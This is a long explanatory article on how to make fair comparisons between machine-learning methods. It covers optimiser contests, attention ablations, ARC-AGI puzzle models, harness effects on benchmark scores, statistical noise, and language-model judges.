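In all these studies, the researchers chose the tuning procedure themselves. AlgoPerf, a public competition for training methods, sets it in advance. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, which had 18 entries from ten teams. The organisers supplied eight training tasks, including speech recognition, translation and the reconstruction of medical scans. They fixed the models, the data and the hardware (a machine with eight Nvidia V100 chips). Entrants controlled little more than the optimiser, the order of the training data and the batch size.

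Each task had a target score and a time limit, and the organisers measured how long each entry took to reach the target. In one contest, entrants named a range for each hyperparameter. The organisers tried five settings from those ranges on every task and kept the fastest run. They did this five times and used the median. In the other contest, entries got no outside tuning, and any time an entry spent tuning itself counted as training time.

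To combine the tasks, the organisers calculated for each entry

ρ(τ) = share of tasks on which it reached the target within τ times the fastest entry's time

The final score is the area under this curve, scaled so that an entry gets 1 if it is fastest on every task. An entry that misses a target gets nothing for that task, so reliable methods score higher than specialized ones.

Distributed Shampoo won the contest with outside tuning, training models about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a well-tuned relative of AdamW called NAdamW. Schedule-Free AdamW, which does not need a plan for lowering the learning rate during training, won the other contest. It was about 8% faster than that contest's baseline and was the only entry to beat it. No entry in either contest reached every target.

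Scoring the entries this fairly took about 49,000 hours, more than five years on a single machine. Engineers also had to improve the code, because entrants could use either of two software libraries, PyTorch and JAX, whose speeds on the same task could at first differ by as much as 60%. Without that work, the rankings might have reflected the choice of library more than the optimiser.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, for 13 entries that each had to use the same settings on all nine tasks. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW won again with a score of 0.57, although it reached only six of the nine targets. The runner-up, with 0.52, was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. But its entrants had set that average to phase in over 500,000 steps, and none of the tasks lasted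 much more than 100,000. The slow average was therefore barely used, and the runner-up was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version of AdEMAMix that did use the slow average came twelfth.

One version of Muon came sixth and another came tenth. The better version used different hyperparameters, a different library and a more efficient way to divide the work among chips. When Kasimbeg and colleagues changed these one at a time, the hyperparameters accounted for about four-fifths of the difference in score. Muon also narrowly missed some targets. It would have come first if every target had been 12% easier, so its rank depended heavily on where the organisers had set them.

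### A simple rival that needs no training

Poor tuning was not the problem in a recent comparison of ways to make language models cheaper to run. Several groups have retrofitted existing models with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and which Qwen3.8 uses in most of its layers, and then trained them further. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with a much simpler method, sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on the most recent tokens and the first four tokens of the text.

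The first four tokens matter because language models learn to put attention on them when they don't need it elsewhere. A model that loses access to them fails badly. Most earlier papers on linear attention included a sliding window without these four tokens, so their tables left out the version that works.

The sliding window, with only 64 tokens and no extra training, had the best average on six short-answer benchmarks for nine of the 11 models tested. It kept 99.0% of the original models' average score. The best retrofit kept 99.1% but needed further training on hundreds of millions of tokens. One of the nine wins is doubtful because the paper reports identical scores for QwQ-32B with and without the window on all six benchmarks.

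A tiny window is not enough for longer tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 75.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems with full attention and none with a 64-token window. With a 512-token window it solved 41.7%, compared with 29.6% for the better of two retrofits. On the long-text test RULER, it scored 22.7% with the 512-token window and 98.6% with full attention.

So the sliding window usually beat the retrofits, but neither could replace full attention. The 512-token window also used more memory than linear attention, which gave it some advantage in that part of the comparison. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues deliberately left out hybrids that keep some layers of full attention, so their result does not count against Kimi Linear or Qwen3.8.

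### What should a fair comparison hold equal?

Both methods need the same training and test data, the same chance to find good settings, equally efficient code and the same target. The comparison should also include the best simple baseline, even when that is only a plain transformer in place of the new part. Agreeing on which resource to equalise is harder, because a new method may use less of one and more of another.

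In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two small image classifiers. They tried 23 settings for each optimiser on each task, then ran the chosen settings five times from matching starting points. After the same amount of training data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. But when they compared progress over the same training time, AdamW was 3% to 7% better on language, while Muon was still about 20% better on images.

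Muon lost its lead on language because its calculations took up more than half of the training time, compared with less than a tenth for AdamW. The relation is simple:

speed-up in time = speed-up in data × relative processing speed

If an old optimiser needs 1.4 times as much data as a new one, the new one finishes about 1.26 times as fast when it processes data at 90% of the old one's speed, but takes nearly twice as long at 40%. Wen and colleagues compared optimisers by how much data they needed, because good code can keep the extra time per step below 10%. But a 10% increase would cancel the 1.1-fold gain they found in their largest model. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic version of Muon on models with fewer than 34 million parameters, and warn that their timings do not apply to large models or faster code.

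Users usually care about time, but comparing by time favours established methods, whose code engineers have improved for years. A good new idea may lose because nobody has written a fast program for it yet. Counting arithmetic operations avoids this problem, since the count does not depend on the chip or on the programmer's skill. But a method with a low count can still be slow if its operations run slowly on real hardware.

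Comparing models with equal numbers of parameters makes sense if memory is the limit, and the numbers are easy to check. But parameter count is a poor measure of computation in a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The largest model that Khona and colleagues trained has 72 billion parameters but uses about eight billion for each token, so it needs the memory of a 72-billion-parameter model but roughly the computation of an eight-billion-parameter one.

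Measuring each method's budget in money covers everything, including chips, electricity and failed trial runs. But money is the least stable measure, since prices change and large companies get discounts. The total also depends on what people include. McGreivy and Hakim note that researchers who report fast neural solvers leave out the cost of producing training data and training the network. If this preparation takes 1,000 hours of computing and the network saves one hour per simulation, researchers have to run 1,000 simulations to break even.

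The best comparison depends on the claim. Researchers should compare a method that supposedly learns from less data with its rival using the same amount of data, and one that supposedly trains faster using the same training time. They can often report both comparisons from the same runs, as Akhtar and colleagues did.

The comparison should also account for how much tuning each method needs. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings of several optimisers on all nine AlgoPerf tasks and calculated average speeds, where 1 means reaching the target just within the time limit. Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51 with the best setting for each task, but with one setting for all nine, Muon averaged 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. A company that trains similar models every month can pay for the search that makes Muon faster, but a small laboratory that trains a single model may be better off with NAdamW.

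## Which part of the system earned the score?

A new system can win a fair comparison for reasons other than those its makers give, as the receipt reader did when its checking module turned out to add little. Researchers have found similar cases among real systems. In 2025 they traced much of a small puzzle-solving network's success to a part that its inventors had said little about. In 2026 one language model got two very different scores on the same games, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning the test software kept.

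### A small network for hard puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and solvers get two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 40.3% for a network with only 27 million parameters, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. The team, most of whom worked at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, credited a design inspired by the brain. Posts about the result drew over four million views on X.

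Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) contains two modules, both small transformers. The low-level module L is for fast, detailed work, and the high-level module H is for slow planning. Each has a state, a set of numbers that it keeps updating. If x stands for the puzzle, a single pass runs this cycle twice:

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x), two times

z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L), once

HRM then reads its answer from z_H.

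An outer loop repeats such passes up to 16 times. After each pass, HRM produces a complete answer and an estimate of whether it should stop. If it continues, the next pass starts from the final states of the last one. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the parameters immediately, so the network is trained to improve unfinished answers.

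HRM also depends on data augmentation. Its makers produce up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating, flipping or shifting the grids or swapping colours. At test time, HRM solves the variants, the program reverses the changes in its answers, and the two most common answers become its two attempts.

Every variant has an identifier. HRM receives only the new grid and this identifier, without the puzzle's example pairs, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that identifier. The training data therefore include the example pairs of the test puzzles, but not the answers that HRM has to give.

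HRM is small for a system that solves such puzzles, but its identifiers make it larger than the headline suggested. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) counts 27.3 million parameters in the network and another 448.7 million in the table that stores numbers for every identifier. The "1,000 training examples" in the announcement were 960 puzzles with 3,988 pairs of grids, which augmentation expanded to about 3.6 million training sequences.

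Wang and colleagues compared HRM with a plain transformer and reported that HRM more than doubled its score. But they had added the two modules and the adaptive loop at the same time, so the comparison could not separate their effects. They also pointed to a resemblance to the brain. After training, H's activity varied along about three times as many dimensions as L's, and they cited a ratio of about 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. As they acknowledged, this evidence was only correlational, so it does not show that the resemblance contributed to the score.

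### What ARC Prize found when it took HRM apart

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, first ran HRM on 100 hidden puzzles, and it scored 32%. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* puts the public score at 41% and calls the nine-point drop larger than usual but within normal variation, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. A model fitted to the public puzzles might have scored 10% or less on the hidden ones. The score was therefore real, but 32% is below the 34.5% that Wang and colleagues had quoted for o3-mini-high.

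The foundation then changed one part of HRM at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Plain transformer of equal size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| One refinement of the answer instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Training only on the 400 evaluation puzzles | 31% |
| 300 variants of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Close to the maximum |
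| 30 variants of each puzzle | Within 4% of the maximum |

The two modules that gave the model its name added about five points at most. The true figure may be lower, because HRM used more computation than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.

Most of the loop's benefit came from using it in training, rather than from running more passes on each puzzle at test time. When ARC Prize allowed only one pass at test time, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

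HRM still scored 31%, only ten points lower, after ARC Prize removed 560 of the 960 training puzzles. So HRM had learned most of what it needed from the example pairs of the puzzles in the test. This was legitimate, since every solver may study those pairs. But a person who has learned to solve such puzzles can attempt a new one straight away, while HRM first has to train on that puzzle's examples.

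The effects in the table do not add up to 41%, because the parts depend on each other. For two parts, researchers can measure this dependence by testing all four combinations:

interaction = s(both) − s(modules only) − s(loop only) + s(neither)

where s is the score. With a single pass, HRM and the transformer did equally well, so s(modules only) and s(neither) cancel out. The few points that remain are the modules' whole contribution, and it appears only when the loop is there too. Someone who tested the modules without the loop would have concluded that they did nothing.

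### What survived of the idea

Other researchers soon removed the hierarchy. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, replaced the two modules with a single module of the same total depth. This version did about as well as HRM and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a looped transformer with one state slightly outperformed HRM on hard Sudokus, while a transformer without a loop still got more than 30 cells wrong per puzzle.

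Rodrigues and Kang also tested the roles of planner and worker by erasing or swapping the two states while HRM was running. The developing solution was mainly in H's state for Sudoku, but in L's state for mazes. The modules do divide the work, but not always into planning and detail.

The loop may not work by gradual reasoning either. Averaged over many Sudokus, HRM's answers improve smoothly from pass to pass. But Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, looked at single puzzles and found that the error usually stayed high for many passes and then suddenly dropped to zero. HRM even failed some Sudokus with one empty cell. Ren and Liu concluded that it was guessing repeatedly, so they increased the number and quality of its guesses by adding easier puzzles to the training data, having it solve altered copies of each puzzle, and combining several saved versions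 of the network. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 96.9%, and none of these changes involved the hierarchy.

The best-known successor is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) kept HRM's two states but used one two-layer network to update both. TRM has 7 million parameters, not counting an identifier table as large as HRM's, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, a version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4%, compared with 55.0% for HRM. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the work won the foundation's first prize for papers in 2025.

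Jolicoeur-Martineau criticised the HRM team for publishing no ablation table and supplied one for TRM. Using separate networks for the two states lowered TRM's Sudoku score to 82.4%. Averaging the network's parameters over the course of training added 7.5 points. The most important change was in how TRM learns. HRM saves memory by tracing errors back through only the last two of the six steps in a pass. This shortcut is mathematically sound if the states have already settled. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that they cannot settle in so few steps, and had TRM trace errors through a complete cycle. With the old shortcut, TRM scored 56.5%, barely more than HRM.

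One of these ablations turned out misleading. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM a single state, its Sudoku score fell by 15.5 points, so both states seemed necessary. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) then built a single-state model that beat TRM by 3.8 points with the same data, number of parameters and computation. Some of the numbers in its state change quickly and others slowly, and it reads its answer only from the slow ones. Even if a system does much worse without a part, redesigning the rest may make that part unnecessary.

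Their result also supports part of the original idea. A mixture of fast and slow changes may still help, even though two modules and two states are unnecessary. *HRM-Text* (2026) offers some further support for HRM. It reports that a language model with the HRM design trained as stably as a Universal Transformer, an older looped design, and did better on later tests.

How much looping helps depends on the task. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained several of these models in one program and added a transformer without a loop:

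| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-1, two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without a loop | 18.3% | 33.5% |
| HRM | 50.0% | 40.3% |
| TRM | 87.4% | 44.6% |
| The team's own looped model | 98.4% | 59.5% |

The looped models are far ahead on Sudoku, but on ARC-AGI-1 the transformer without a loop is only about seven points behind HRM, so looping may matter less there than ARC Prize's ablation suggested. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also compared shared modules with separate ones at equal size, and neither was consistently better. Their model has no separate modules, and they attribute its success mainly to more stable training.

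TRM depends on its identifiers as much as HRM does. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public copy of TRM that scored 40%. When they replaced each puzzle's identifier with a blank or random one, it solved no puzzles. When they took one answer per puzzle instead of a vote over 1,000 variants, its score fell to 29.25%. TRM reached 38.25% after its first step of looping, and the remaining steps added about two points.

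Small looped networks are therefore a real advance on some hard puzzles, especially Sudoku. The HRM team was right about the score and the value of repeated computation, but mostly wrong about the hierarchy.

### One model, two scores

The newest version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells them the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human median.

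In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games with two harnesses. The model reasons privately before each action in both, but the harnesses differ in what they let it keep afterwards.

The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model's private reasoning disappears after each action, and only the notes it writes carry forward. Astra wrote these in a dense shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the record grows too long, the software condenses it, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

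ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at each setting for how much the model reasons. The costs below are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
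| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Going from low to maximum effort added 45.2 points with the standard harness but only 0.6 with the adapter. Astra needed much less reasoning when it could keep its conclusions than when it had to work out the game afresh before each action. However, the adapter scores are so close to 100% that more effort could hardly have raised them.

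The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. The adapter used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.66 times as fast on the combinations of game and effort that Astra solved with both harnesses.

### Why 99.9% against 7.8% misled

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% next to 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so Astra had a better harness as well as being the newer model.

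Many news sites repeated the comparison. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had repeated it without mentioning the harness. The fair comparison, from ARC Prize's standard tests, is 62.7% against 7.8%. This is still an eightfold improvement in about two months, so OpenAI had an impressive result without the mismatched numbers.

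Readers would need four scores, one for each model in each harness, to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The launch post doesn't include Sol's score with the adapter. OpenAI had already measured something similar on the public games, where the two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. If they raised its score on the hidden games by the same factor, it would be about 22%. Astra would still lead by a factor of four or five, instead of nearly 13.

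### Was the standard harness unfair?

OpenAI had published those figures for Sol on 29 July, more than a month before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that a model able to solve open mathematical problems did so badly at simple games. After looking at the attempts, it attributed the poor scores to the harness.

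After every action, the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning. Sol's context still held its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the message history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so Sol no longer had a full record of what it had tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the oldest messages instead of deleting them, the score nearly tripled and the number of output tokens fell to a sixth.

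OpenAI argued that it trains its models under these conditions, that customers use them the same way, and that ARC Prize had underestimated Sol by testing it in an unfamiliar setup. The comparison of optimisers in the previous section supports part of this argument, since identical settings can favour one method over another. A harness that deletes private reasoning does the most harm to a model trained to rely on that reasoning.

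ARC Prize replied in its report on Astra that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one shows how models from different companies compare when they all use the same minimal interface. ARC Prize believes that a future, fully general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores.

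This is a good solution, because each harness has a weakness that the other avoids. A low score with the standard harness may reflect a poor fit between the model and the interface, while one company's lead with adapters may come from better memory software. For comparisons with people, the adapter seems closer to the conditions they play under, because they remember why they made their last move. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

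ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness built by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had supplied much of the solution. OpenAI's two settings preserve what the model has worked out for itself and contain no advice about the games, so this objection does not apply to them.

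Other harnesses fall in between. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The team reran games that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raised the score somewhat. Even so, the same model has scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% on the same set of games in three harnesses. Schema's strategy is general enough to work on many games, but people devised it, so both Sol and Schema deserve credit for the 95.35%.

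### An idea, a model or a system?

Before testing a claim, researchers should state whether it is about an idea, a model or a whole system, and then test that unit.

To test an idea such as HRM's hierarchy, researchers should build two versions of the system that differ only in that idea, and tune both. Both versions also have to perform well enough for a difference to show. Neri and colleagues added an intermediate state to HRM, TRM and a related model, but had only one graphics processor for training. All the versions solved almost no puzzles, so the team rightly left open whether the extra state helps. An idea may also help with Sudoku but do little for other puzzles, so one benchmark is rarely enough.

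To test whether a model earned its score, researchers should run it and its rivals in the same harness, and preferably repeat the comparison in at least one other. If the ranking stays the same with a minimal interface and with each developer's own memory features, the harness is unlikely to explain it. If the ranking changes, they should report both results and avoid naming a single best model.

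A test of a whole system can leave the harness, tools and voting in place, because users get them together. A fair comparison is then with other complete systems on a similar budget. ARC Prize's annual contest works this way. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that all the winning entries are open source and run offline. Outsiders can therefore take the entries apart to find out which ideas helped.

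A customer has to know which configuration a score describes. The Next Web points out that any developer can switch on the two settings behind Astra's 99.9%. But a developer who builds a product without them is using a system closer to the one that scored 62.7%.

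## Is the lead larger than chance and the choice of tasks would produce?

Even with the same harness and equally careful tuning, one system can score higher than another by luck. Scores depend partly on random choices during a run, which questions are in the test, and which tasks the organisers include in the average. The smaller the lead, the more easily one of these could have produced it.

### The same test, run again

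Programs that learn or write text make random choices based on a starting number called a random seed. A different seed can change the order of the training data or the words in a finished model's answers.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this effect on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures (the temperature sets how random the choice of words is), and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times without changing anything. For each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

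The scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, and a tiny difference can change a word in the output. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same problem began with 93 identical tokens. Then one run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

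Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, researchers need two runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement, nine runs for a two-point improvement and 36 for a one-point improvement.

Chance affects scores more on very short tests. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest widely used as a benchmark, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that changing the seed alone could move the score by up to 15 points. Several groups had reported higher scores after further training a small DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. All of their gains fell within the range of scores that the original model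 got with different seeds. Gains from training on worked solutions held up better, so not all of the field's progress was due to chance.

### A finite number of questions

A system that gave the same answers every time would still have a partly accidental score, because another 500 questions of the same kind would have produced a different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

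SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true success rate lies within about two standard errors of the score (1.96, to be exact) in 95% of such tests.

Suppose model A solves 415 of 500 questions and model B solves 400, so they score 83% and 80%. Their standard errors are 1.7 and 1.8 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.7² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead is therefore 3 points plus or minus 4.8, so B could be the better model.

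But this calculation ignores the fact that both models took the same test. Questions that both solve or both fail don't help to separate them. Only the disagreements matter. If A alone solves b questions and B alone solves c, a paired comparison gives

SE of the lead = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If A solved 30 questions that B missed, and B solved 15 that A missed, the standard error of the lead is 1.3 points. The lead is then 3 points, give or take 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If those counts were 60 and 45, the margin of error would be 4 points and the lead could be luck. The totals are 415 and 400 in both cases, so readers need the results for each question to know which case applies.

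When those results are missing, the standard error of a single model's score is a rough estimate of the standard error of a paired lead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are usually close. For scores near 80% on 500 questions, a lead therefore has to be about 3.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. In SubQ's launch post, its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of this size was one point, or five problems.

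The same rule shows how long a test has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of δ, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need about

n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / δ²

questions. At a success rate of 80%, that is about 1,400 questions for a three-point lead and 12,600 for a one-point lead.

Researchers need fewer questions if they collect several answers to each. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance when researchers treat the scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

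Extra questions help less if they are closely related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) makes a similar correction for models that predict time series, such as electricity demand. On one leaderboard, with data from 19 sources, the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten could all be due to chance.

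A fairly short test can rank models well. Benchek and colleagues had at most 160 accounting tasks for each comparison, but 34 of the 36 gaps between their nine models were statistically significant. The other two gaps were 1.2 and 1.9 points. They compared models task by task, averaged three runs and gave partial credit, which yields more information per task than a pass or a fail.

### Why record scores tend to be too high

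The top score on a leaderboard is also too high on average, because among several equally good systems, the one that was luckiest with the questions comes first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much chance in the selection of tasks inflates a top score. They drew thousands of random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranked the systems again on each one. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%, which they estimate was 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The plausible ranks of the top 13 entries overlapped so much that the team put them all in one leading group.

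### The benchmark lottery

Many leaderboards average the scores on several tasks, so the choice of tasks can decide the winner. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *The Benchmark Lottery*. They recalculated the ranking of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, then a standard suite of eight language tasks, using smaller sets of those tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first.

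On Long Range Arena, a benchmark suite for models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues ranked separately. It won by doing fairly well on all of them. That consistency is a merit, but a user who needed a model for only one of those tasks would have done better with a different one.

The SuperGLUE models came from the study by Narang and colleagues, which had found little difference between most of them, so it is not surprising that the winner changes easily. Dehghani and colleagues also argued more broadly that a method can look superior because the field happened to settle on tasks that suit it. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, an earlier suite, involved comparing two pieces of text, which favoured transformers that could read both together. Dehghani and colleagues did not show that other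 tasks would have led the field to a different design.

### Three tests for a claimed lead

*Position* (Oh, 2026) gives three tests for this problem that anyone can apply to a published table of results. They are for cases where A has the better average, and they use A's lead over B on each of k tasks, written δ₁ to δₖ.

- The effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads: d = mean(δ) / sd(δ). It shows whether the lead is large compared with its variation from task to task.
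- The win rate is the share of tasks on which A does better: WR = (number of tasks with δᵢ > 0) / k.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal wipes out A's lead: BP = (fewest tasks to remove) / k. To find it, remove A's best tasks one by one until A no longer leads.

Suppose A and B compete on ten tasks. A wins one task by 12 points, loses six by 1 point each and wins three by half a point each. The leads add up to 12 − 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 points, so A is ahead by 0.75 points on average and would rank higher on a leaderboard. It fails all three tests:

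| Test | A against B | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size | 0.75 / 4.02 = 0.19 | more than 0.2 |
| Win rate | 4 / 10 = 40% | more than 60% |
| Breakdown point | 1 / 10 = 10% | more than 20% |

Without the task that A won by 12 points, B would lead by half a point on average. In these results, A is much better at one task and slightly worse at most others, so calling it state of the art would mislead most readers.

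Oh calls a lead fragile if it fails at least one test. Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, video, tables of data and forecasting, and on most of them compared every pair among the top 20 models. In just over half of the roughly 1,700 comparisons, the lead was fragile. The share ranged from 39% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, to 75% on a forecasting leaderboard. The ten leaderboards come from only seven benchmarks, because Oh split one into three types of task and scored another in two ways.

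For the same forecasting models and data, 62% of the leads were fragile when the score was the average size of the errors, and 75% were fragile when it was the average squared error. The share was higher with squared errors because squaring gives a few very large errors much more weight, so a single unusual dataset can determine the ranking.

Leads were most often fragile among the best models. On MMLU, 53% of the leads within the top ten were fragile, compared with 39% within the top 20 and 20% within the top 60. A wider group includes many pairs of a strong model and a mediocre one, and the strong model usually wins on nearly every subject. The top models have similar averages but different strengths, so a few subjects can decide their order. First and second place were 0.07 points apart. Announcements of a new state of the art usually concern narrow leads like these.

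### When a language model does the marking

Open-ended tasks, such as writing letters or giving advice, have no answer key, so many benchmarks use another language model as a judge. The judge either gives each answer a score or picks the better of two. This adds a source of error, because a judge may consistently favour one system's style.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the problem with about 350,000 judgements. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each, using questions from the popular benchmarks MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Anand also tested a set of questions chosen to separate systems well. In simplified form, the smallest difference between two systems that stands out from the noise is

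1.96 × √(2 × (Q/n + J/j + R/(n × j)))

Here n is the number of questions and j the number of judges. Q measures how much the systems' relative scores vary from question to question, J measures how much they vary from judge to judge, and R covers the remaining variation. Adding questions shrinks the terms with Q and R but leaves J/j unchanged, so with only one judge, no number of questions would remove the effect of that judge's preferences.

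With one judge and the usual number of questions, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.41 and 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. Anand then collected 60 improvements claimed in published papers and converted them to the same scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points, less than the smallest detectable difference on any of the benchmarks.

Most of the 60 papers used their own benchmarks, whose limits nobody has measured. The best evidence comes from the 17 gains on MT-Bench. All were below the limit of 0.54 points for its usual 80 questions, and their median was 0.17 points. Anand's panel included an old judge and a deliberately weak one, and his scoring instructions were cruder than MT-Bench's own. Using MT-Bench's instructions lowered the limit for 30 questions only from 0.61 to 0.56 points.

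These limits apply to the claim that judges in general would prefer the new system. They would be lower for a claim about one particular judge's preference, but that claim is less interesting.

Few papers give readers enough information to check whether a lead could be due to chance. Of 227 papers that used a model as a judge to compare systems, only about one in five stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once, and fewer than half reported any measure of uncertainty.

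Running the same judge again addresses only part of the uncertainty in a ranking. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge ten models' answers ten times with identical settings. About 5% of the individual verdicts changed on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and the same models stayed at the top. The limited number of questions caused more uncertainty, leaving four to six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking too close to separate. The results also depended on the judge. Of 15 cases where Ayyagari expected one model to rank above another, twelve held in every run with Gemini, but only eight held with all the judges that tested them.

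Judges agree much more when they pick the better of two answers than when they score each answer alone. In a smaller experiment with four judges, Anand found that one judge picking between answers was enough for a reliable ranking. But a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first, which is more than the median gain of 7 points in 53 published comparisons of this type. Researchers can cancel this bias by showing every pair in both orders.

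### Arbitrary thresholds and small gains

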